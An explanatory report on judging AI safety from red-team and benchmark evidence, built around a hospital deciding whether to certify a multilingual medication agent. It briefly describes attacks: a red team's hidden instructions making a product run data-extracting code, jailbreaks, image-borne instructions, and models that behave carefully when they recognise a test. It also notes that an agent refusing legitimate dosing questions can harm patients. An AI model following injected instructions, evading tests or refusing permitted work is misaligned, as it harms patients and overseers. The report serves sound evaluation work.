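A skilled attacker who adapts to the model's answers can provide much stronger evidence than a fixed list of requests. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the attacker succeeds against unsafe models and how often against acceptable ones. A model counts as acceptable here if its risk in use is low enough, even if a determined expert can sometimes break it. The figures below are illustrative.

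| Success against unsafe models | Success against acceptable models | Ratio if the attack succeeds | Ratio if the attack fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 0.11 |
| 90% | 85% | 1.06 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 1 |

All three attackers have the same high success rate against unsafe models. In the last row, neither success nor failure helps to tell the two kinds of model apart. In the first row, one failed attack campaign is about as strong evidence of safety as 4,400 fixed requests without a failure, if the failure rate that would worry the evaluator is 0.1%. In the later of the two prompt injection competitions, participants broke all 13 models, so an evaluator could separate the better models from the worse by how often attacks succeeded, but not by whether any had.

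Kaur warns that an expert who sends 100 messages, choosing each one based on the last answer, has run one trial, not 100. A second trial means starting again with a different person or random seed and no notes from the first.

To fill in a row of this table for a real attack, an evaluator has to run the attack against a model known to have the flaw and against models known to be acceptable. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build models with known flaws but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. Even a measured success rate will be too high if an unsafe target recognises the test and behaves carefully but the reference model doesn't. A failed attack is then weaker evidence that the target is safe.

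The false alarm rate on acceptable models is harder to estimate than the detection rate, and a cautious estimate of it can understate the danger when an alarm goes off. Suppose a test raises no alarm on 100 acceptable models and detects 30% of flawed ones. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the false alarm rate is about 3%, and an evaluator who uses that figure gets a likelihood ratio of 10. The true false alarm rate may be far lower, which would make the ratio far higher.

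Winkler and colleagues took up the subject because of a case like this. The newborn daughter of their co-author Smith was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Her chance of having the disorder was under 2% if the false positive rate was set at the rule of three's upper limit, but about 5% if it was set at a best estimate that included medical experts' views.

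### Ratios from transfer experiments

The hospital example used an invented ratio of 4, but evaluators could measure real ratios with transfer experiments. The ratio is the odds that an attack works on the target given that it worked on the source, divided by the odds that it works on the target in general. In the earlier example with 1,000 requests, a failure in setting A raised the chance of a failure in setting B from 5% to 40%. The odds went from 50/950 to 40/60, so the ratio is 12.7.

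To calculate such a ratio, the evaluator needs the transfer rate and the target's general failure rate on comparable attacks, including those that failed on the source. Chang and colleagues ran every prompt on every model, so the evaluator can get both figures from their data. The organisers of the prompt injection competition reran only successful attacks. Using the success rate of all the participants' attempts as the general rate would make that rate too low and the ratio too high, because those attempts include many rough first drafts.

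Measured ratios would still have limits. Most transfer experiments track individual attacks rather than the weaknesses behind them. The ratios also come from particular pairs of systems, which will not include the pair that matters to the hospital. Evidence from many pairs of chatbots and hospital assistants would be better, but few such pairs may be available. If the counts in the example of 200 assistants were real data, the ratio of 4 would have a 95% interval from about 1.7 to 9.6. With the starting estimate held at 5%, the chance that the assistant has the flaw could then range from 8% to 33%.

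Evaluators can multiply the likelihood ratios from several findings only if the findings are unrelated. If two unrelated failures each have a ratio of 4, together they raise the estimate from 5% to 46%. If the second is a rewording of the first and would almost certainly have worked too, the estimate should stay close to 17%, where the first failure alone would put it. Likewise, 30 successful prompts built on one trick are much closer to one finding than to 30.

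The same care applies when several things change at once. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) gives an example from legal work. One study finds that systems with higher benchmark scores write fewer defective drafts, and another finds that review by lawyers removes a certain share of defects. Combining these results to predict the quality of the finished work assumes that both apply to the same cases and that review works equally well whichever system wrote the draft.

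The hospital would be making a similar unsupported inference if it combined the effect of Swahili, measured on a bare model, with the effect of the harness, measured in English. Even if each tripled the failure rate, the two together might not multiply it by nine. The harness might translate every message into English first, or include a filter that works only in English. The hospital can measure the combined effect only by testing the assistant in Swahili.

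### Adjusting a failure rate for different requests

Sometimes the hospital needs a failure rate rather than the chance that a flaw exists. If only the mix of requests differs between the test and the target, the evaluator can reweight the test results:

target's failure rate = sum over request types of (failure rate for the type × the type's share in the target)

Suppose the assistant fails on 1% of questions about one drug and 8% of questions about several drugs taken together. If 90% of questions are about one drug, the overall failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8% = 1.7%. On a ward where only 40% of questions are about one drug, the rate is 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 8% = 5.2%. The ward's rate is higher because more of its questions are the harder kind, even though the assistant is no worse at either kind.

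The formula needs a reliable failure rate for every type of question, and a clean overall result can hide the lack of one. Suppose a model safely answers all the questions in a test, 500 about one drug and 20 about several. The upper limit on the pooled failure rate is 0.57%, but 20 safe answers are compatible with a failure rate as high as 13.9% on questions about several drugs. At that rate, the overall failure rate on the second ward would be 8.3% even if the model never failed on questions about one drug. A test with no questions about several drugs would put no limit on the failure rate for that type.

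Kaur tested how well standard benchmarks cover ordinary use by comparing AdvBench and HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On two measures of similarity in wording or meaning, the benchmark requests scored 0.18 and 0.19 with one another but about 0.06 with the real queries. Some gap was inevitable because harmful requests differ from everyday ones. Kaur gives no figure for how similar the real queries are to one another, and a very varied collection would score low against any narrow test.

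The comparison shows that a clean benchmark result can't be used as an estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use. It doesn't show that the benchmarks misrepresent real attacks, because the collection samples ordinary use and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the benchmarks with. Different wording also doesn't prove that a model will fail at a different rate.

Reweighting also assumes that the failure rate for each type stays the same in the target. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) explains when a similar assumption is justified for treatment effects. In its example, doctors want to apply the results of a Los Angeles trial in New York, where people are older. If the treatment has the same effect at each age in both cities, the doctors can weight the effect for each age group by that group's share of New York's population.

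Suppose the researchers recorded language skill instead of age, and skill matters only because it correlates with age. If New Yorkers score differently because they are older, the Los Angeles result needs some adjustment. If people in the two cities are the same ages and New Yorkers just learn language skills earlier, the result applies unchanged, and reweighting it by skill would make it wrong. The recorded data can be identical in both cases. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that whether a result carries over is a causal question that can't be answered with statistics alone.

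The hospital could make this mistake by sorting requests by length. Suppose the model fails more often on long messages in the test because they tend to involve several drugs. The hospital should expect more failures if the nurses write long messages for the same reason. But if their messages are long because they begin with polite greetings, reweighting by length would give a failure rate that is too high.

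The product can also change the mix of questions. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that what users type depends partly on the model's responses, the interface and the way people work. If an assistant gives vague answers, nurses will ask more follow-up questions, and the assistant may fail more often on those. Records of how nurses questioned the old assistant would then give the wrong weights for the new one, so the weights have to come from nurses using the new product.

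Pearl and Bareinboim suggest drawing a diagram of what causes what and marking every place where the two settings might differ. For two wards with the same assistant, the only mark might be on the mix of questions, and reweighting is then reasonable. A change of language or harness can change the failure rate for the same request, so the mark also goes on the model's response. Reweighting can't correct for that, and the evaluator needs new tests. The largest errors in OpenAI's forecasts of live failure rates came from differences in the environment rather than in what users asked.

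### Forecasting failures too rare to see in a test

Even when the setting stays the same, a product in use will receive far more requests than any test includes. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures at that scale from a small test in which nothing went wrong. They use the fact that a model can answer the same query differently each time. Two queries may both get safe answers, even if the chance of a harmful answer is 1 in 100 for the first and 1 in a million for the second. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability, p.

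Small probabilities add up. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%. Often, though, most of the risk comes from a few queries with unusually high probabilities, so Jones and colleagues forecast how high the highest will be. They convert each probability to a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare maximums, suggests that the highest scores should often rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

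Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight-line trend continues, it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest query in 10,000 should have a probability of about 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 10^−1.78, or 1.7%. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would probably have found no failures.

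Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests for dangerous chemical and biological information to forecast how likely the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 such requests was to elicit it. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% figure cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were typically wrong by a factor of 3,000 or more, though many of the probabilities were tiny.

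For most of these forecasts, Jones and colleagues measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, because estimating the chance of any harmful answer would have taken too many samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate that second chance with fewer samples. They sample from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration. If a harmful answer has a 1 in 10 chance of coming from the altered model and a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming from the original, each appearance counts as a thousandth of a failure. This method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, but the evaluator needs access to the model's weights.

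Asking a model once can miss harmful answers that appear over many tries. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 plain harmful requests when asked once, and to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries. Ordinary rewording could also change the probability of a harmful answer. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the most dangerous of 25 paraphrases.

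Angell and colleagues used 30% of a set of reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. But they split the set at random, so most of the "unseen" requests were paraphrases of ones already in the test. Jones and colleagues likewise assume that test and live queries come from the same source, and didn't study what happens when the sources differ.

A change of setting can alter both the height and the slope of the line. Suppose that in Swahili, as in English, one query in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶, but one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³ instead of 10⁻⁴. The exponent now halves with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, and the riskiest of 100,000 queries has a probability of about 18%, compared with 1.7% in English. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports real differences of this kind. Its estimates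 of how often models use extreme amounts of computing resources varied substantially with both the model and the source of the prompts.

Attackers cause a different problem. They change their queries in response to the model, so a line fitted to last month's attempts doesn't predict a new technique.

The hospital's supplier could still use the method if it fits the line using the nurses' own messages and the finished assistant. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the estimate after release as real queries come in. If the highest elicitation probabilities rise, the supplier could then learn of the risk before any nurse receives a harmful answer.

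## Certifying a broad deployment on narrow findings

Suppose the hospital calculates a 17% chance that its assistant shares the chatbot's flaw. It still has to decide whether to deploy the assistant. Certifying an AI product means vouching that it is acceptable for a particular use, and that use will involve far more conversations than anyone has tested. Developers, evaluators and regulators disagree about when certification is justified.

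### One failure against a general claim of safety

A single harmful answer refutes an unqualified claim that a model is safe, no matter how many other tests come back clean. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) mainly argues for testing products, but it also gives a practical reason to take one failure seriously. A flaw in one product can leave many others vulnerable if attackers can exploit it through a general technique. An evaluator who dismisses such a failure as local could be wrong about every product built on the model.

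However, a rule that rejects any model after one failure would exclude every model. Participants in the later prompt injection competition broke all 13 models. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, conclude from their work at Microsoft that securing AI systems will never be finished. The hospital needs to know whether harmful answers are rare enough, and mild enough, for its nurses' work. How much one failure counts against the model being safe enough for that work depends on the failure's likelihood ratio.

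The strict rule makes sense for harms that nobody would accept even once. If a tester repeatedly gets a model to give usable help with a weapon of mass destruction, a 99% refusal rate hardly matters, because an attacker needs only one answer. For lesser harms, a reproduced failure is a reason to withhold any general certificate of safety and look for the cause.

### The model or the finished product

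Microsoft's red team (Bullwinkel and colleagues) and researchers at Scale AI (Wang and colleagues) both want testers to concentrate on finished products. The Microsoft team reports that applications built on the same model can be vulnerable to very different attacks, and that an attack on the model alone may not work in production. In one operation, the team used instructions in a low-resource language to learn about a product's internal functions, then used hidden instructions to make the product write and run code that extracted private data. A tester who examined only the model, or tested only in English, would have missed that sequence.

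The danger of a failure depends on how a model is used as well as on the software. The same model could help a novelist or summarise patient records, and a mistake in patient records is much more dangerous. Wang and colleagues also want tests to cover a product's surroundings, including its monitoring, staff and users. For example, a company can ban a user who keeps attacking its product, and no test of the weights would show how well that works.

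These are good arguments, and the harness experiments support them. But insisting on the deployed product means testing after people have started using it. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) compares what testers can learn at each stage of development. Only the released product fully represents the safeguards in use, including the enforcement of policies against misuse. A small pilot limits how many people use the product before it is tested, but some still do.

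Testing safeguards only in combination can also hide a weak one, because a strong one can make up for it. Wang and colleagues therefore advise testing them separately as well as together.

The maker of a nursing assistant cannot be expected to find out whether the underlying model could help someone design a weapon. The model's developer is much better placed to do that. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in an international report on AI safety research, list "validated deployment" among ten principles for managing agents. They conclude that no single party can ensure an agent's safety, because responsibility is spread across developers, deployers, cloud companies and open-source projects.

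The hospital should therefore certify the product and treat tests of the model as evidence. Those tests are strong evidence about dangerous knowledge stored in the weights, but very weak evidence about whether the product will make a wrong entry in a patient's record.

### Certificates with conditions attached

Another approach is to certify a model only for conditions set out in advance. Anthropic did something like this in 2025, when it argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. According to *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic also argued that its assessment applied to future models within a specified scope.

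A conditional claim can be true and testable when a general one is neither. If an evaluator certifies a model as "acceptable for pharmacists who write in English, in this version, without permission to change records," the hospital knows what the evaluator tested and when to stop relying on the result. The weakness is that the evaluator has to know which conditions matter. For example, few people would have thought to exclude DrugAgent by name before Lee and colleagues ran their chemistry experiment.

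METR's later reviews show how much a certificate depends on the reasons behind it. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic (2026) made a chain of claims about misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. One claim is that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe, undetected misalignment unlikely in the new ones. The report lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which would make earlier models a poor guide to later ones.

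Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

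If a test would probably have given a reassuring result whether the risk was low or high, its likelihood ratio is close to 1. METR could still accept the conclusion because the model's capabilities were limited, but that reason no longer holds once a more capable model arrives. Good evidence about training might have applied to the next model too.

The review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR assessed Anthropic's argument without testing the models. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions. METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested because it had seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, so a hospital that read only that version would have been more reassured than METR was.

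METR's two reviews of a separate risk, that models might automate research and development, follow a similar pattern. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed an early warning threshold. The threshold finding is more useful to anyone relying on a conditional certificate, because it concerns how close the models are to falling outside the certificate's conditions.

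### Whether a few tests can stand in for many

Nobody can test every attack in every language on every product. If failures tend to occur together, as the general factor across models suggests, a small, well-chosen set of tests might represent the rest. The industry consortium MLCommons takes roughly this approach in its jailbreak benchmark, which covers each main category of attack but not every variant.

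*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm. The models received the requests first plainly and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques, and the results were usable for eleven attacks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% for the rewritten ones.

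Hardly any of the models were close to that average. The three smaller ones got worse by about 21 points on average, so the other five must have averaged about zero change. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues can't tell whether these models resisted the attacks, failed to understand the rewritten requests, or gave answers that the automated judge failed to decode.

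Plain requests turned out to be a poor substitute for attacks. The table shows four of the eleven kinds of harm.

| Kind of harm | Unsafe, plain request | Unsafe, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 16.05% |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% |

Someone who tested only plain requests would have worried least about violent crime, where attacks caused the largest increase in unsafe answers. The two columns still have a correlation of about 0.5 across all eleven kinds of harm. The plain figures are also imprecise, because 1.56% is just three unsafe answers from eight models given 24 requests each.

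A more serious doubt concerns the judge's accuracy. Maple and colleagues tested it on 859 human-labelled answers to only 15 requests and found that it missed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. With those error rates, it would flag at least 37.9% of any set of answers, even if all of them were safe. But it flagged only 18.65% of the benchmark answers under attack, so its false-alarm rate on the benchmark must have been far lower, and its true error rates there are unknown. If it raised false alarms more often on attacked requests than on plain ones, part of the 7.57-point increase comes from the judge's errors.

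The increase was 19.8 points in an earlier version of the benchmark. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the lower figure as evidence that models have become safer, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed between versions. The average for the three smaller models is close to the old result, so the choice of models may explain much of the drop.

MLCommons grades each model relative to a reference model, so its grades don't establish whether a model's rate of unsafe responses is acceptable. A grade of "Good" means a rate between half and one and a half times the reference model's. The benchmark excludes agents, images and multi-turn conversations. It also excludes specialised advice, which is probably the category closest to a nurse's questions about doses. The hospital could use the benchmark to drop a bad open model from a shortlist, but not to approve an assistant.

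Running only a few tests generally gives better grounds for refusing certification than for granting it. One well-chosen attack can show that an agent leaks patient records, but showing that it doesn't takes a much broader search.

### What the rules require

The European Union has the most detailed rules on whether test results hold outside the test. Its AI Act puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice offers them one way to comply. The Code is voluntary, and signing it is not conclusive proof of compliance (drafters' statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*). The version published by the European Commission (2025) limits the safety chapter to providers of models that pose systemic risks, such as major accidents or threats to public health. The chapter does not apply to providers of AI systems, so the maker of the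 hospital's assistant would normally fall outside it.

The Code requires model evaluations to have external validity. In the text reproduced in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial online edition, this means that results must be fit to serve as a proxy for how the model behaves outside the test. A provider can show this by documenting the test environment, how it differs from the real world and how varied it is. This list is sensible, but it sets no standard for how much the test environment may differ from the real world. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises a further requirement, that testers draw out a model's abilities in ways that match both likely attackers and the model's expected use.

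Before releasing a model, a provider has to send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the release and describes the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The report is effectively a conditional certificate, and the provider has to update it if one of those conditions occurs, if the model gains new tools or further training, or if its use in products changes materially. Serious incidents, near misses and evidence that undermines the tests' external validity also require an update. For a deliberate change, the provider has to finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

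The Code also lets a provider rely on evaluations of another model. If a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, the provider can skip some duties:

- giving outside evaluators free access to the model after release;
- updating the report every six months;
- publishing a summary of the report, an exemption that the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* also describes.

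According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a provider can skip independent evaluation before release if its model is similar enough to another model. Comparable benchmark scores are part of the test for similarity, and the provider has to justify the comparison in its report.

Whether narrow findings can support a broad deployment depends on the risk. If a model knows less biology than a reference model that couldn't help build a weapon, it probably can't help either. But general ability was a poor guide to resistance to attack in the prompt injection competitions, so similar benchmark scores don't justify skipping fresh attacks on the new model.

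American rules mostly apply to the company that develops a model. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. An Illinois law that takes effect at the same time is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

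Under a voluntary White House accord in September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

| Rule | Attaches to | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The model, in each relevant version | Assess and justify the risk, and reassess after material changes |
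| New York RAISE Act | The developer | Publish a safety framework and report incidents |
| Illinois law | The developer | Undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 |
| White House accord | Six companies | Form safety teams and hire outside auditors |

None of the four requires anyone to certify a finished product for a particular hospital. An auditor might confirm that a developer followed its own safety framework even if no one had tested the model in Swahili. The hospital's supplier can at least ask the developer for information. Developers that sign the Code's transparency chapter agree to give companies that build on their models the information they need to understand the models' capabilities and limits, normally within 14 days.

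### A decision about a multilingual agent

Suppose the supplier now offers the hospital an agent built on the same model as the tester's English chatbot. The agent works in Swahili and English, reads referral letters and can change patient records. An evaluator has the transcript of the chatbot explaining how to misuse a medicine, and must recommend whether to refuse the agent a certificate, grant a limited one or approve it fully.

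The evaluator can't test everything at once, so the first tests should be those that need few resources or that check for damage staff could not undo.

| Order | Test | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeat the original request many times on the chatbot and on the bare model | It is quick, and shows whether the failure is stable and whether it comes from the model |
| 2 | Try to make the agent alter or send records wrongly, including through instructions hidden in letters | The damage may be permanent, and the chatbot test could not have revealed it |
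| 3 | Have Swahili speakers rebuild the tester's technique and write their own questions about medicines | Most nurses will use Swahili, where the English result is weak evidence |
| 4 | Give the agent ordinary work, including legitimate questions about overdoses | An agent that refuses these can also harm patients |
| 5 | Look for less closely related failures, such as agreeing with a nurse's mistake | The jailbreak says little about them |

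After the first test, the evaluator should use the finished agent and a copy of the records system.

Refusing certification is justified if the agent damages or leaks records in realistic use and no available restriction prevents it. Refusal is also justified if the supplier won't identify the model version or provide logs of what the agent tried to do, because the evaluator then can't tell what a certificate would cover. The chatbot transcript alone does not justify refusal.

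A limited certificate is appropriate for an agent whose failures can be contained. It might let the agent draft entries for a nurse to approve, but not save them itself, and exclude questions about the medicines it failed on. The certificate should list the model version, harness, languages, permissions and users it covers. Full approval requires a good explanation of the original failure and enough tests of the finished agent without a failure, with more tests needed if a failure would do more harm. In the best case, the original failure came from the chatbot's own instructions, and the model refuses the same request without them.

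Delay also has a downside, because a sound agent prevents mistakes. As an invented example, suppose that in its first month a sound agent would prevent 4 serious medication errors with full permissions, or 3 if limited to drafts. An agent with the flaw would prevent just as many, but it would also cause 40 errors with full permissions, or 4 with drafts only, because nurses would catch the rest. If p is the chance that the agent has the flaw, the expected number of errors prevented, minus those caused, is 4 − 40p with full permissions and 3 − 4p with drafts only.

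| Chance of the flaw | Full permissions | Drafts only | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +3.6 | +3.0 | Approve |
| 5% | +2.0 | +2.8 | Limit |
| 17% | −2.8 | +2.3 | Limit |
| 80% | −28.0 | −0.2 | Refuse |

The evaluator should approve the agent if the chance of the flaw is below about 2.8%, refuse it if the chance is above 75%, and limit it in between. If the evaluator treated the chatbot's failure as general and refused the agent at a 17% chance, the hospital would have 2.3 preventable errors a month. Suppliers would also have less reason to look for failures if every one they reported blocked all their products.

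More severe errors can reverse the decision. If the errors that the agent causes are irreversible, and so ten times as bad as those it prevents, the limit for approval falls to about 0.3% and the limit for refusal to 7.5%. The 17% estimate is above the limit for refusal, so the evaluator should refuse even the drafts-only version until further tests lower the estimate.

### What should reopen the decision

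The hospital could use much of the EU Code's list of reasons for updating a report, but different changes call for different tests. A newly pretrained model needs a wider search for new attacks than one with only new post-training. The hospital would need to repeat the tests for irreversible damage after adding tools or permissions, and to have native speakers test any new language.

A new kind of input should also reopen the decision. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a model that accepts images, it usually refused illegal requests in text but often complied when the instructions were in a picture. If the agent starts to accept photographs of referral letters, the earlier results for typed text don't cover them. Switching to a more capable model can also introduce weaknesses, even if nothing else changes, because some attacks fail on small models only because those models can't decode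 them.

Other triggers come from outside the product, such as a serious incident or near miss with a similar agent, a new attack that works on many models, or evidence that the agent recognised the original tests. The hospital should also reopen the decision if it gives the agent to patients, who will catch fewer mistakes than nurses. Correcting a screen's layout doesn't require reopening it, unless the correction changes what nurses see before they approve an entry.

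The hospital can reopen the decision without switching the agent off. While the evaluator runs the relevant tests, the agent can go back to only writing drafts for a nurse to approve, as long as the nurse would catch the new problem.
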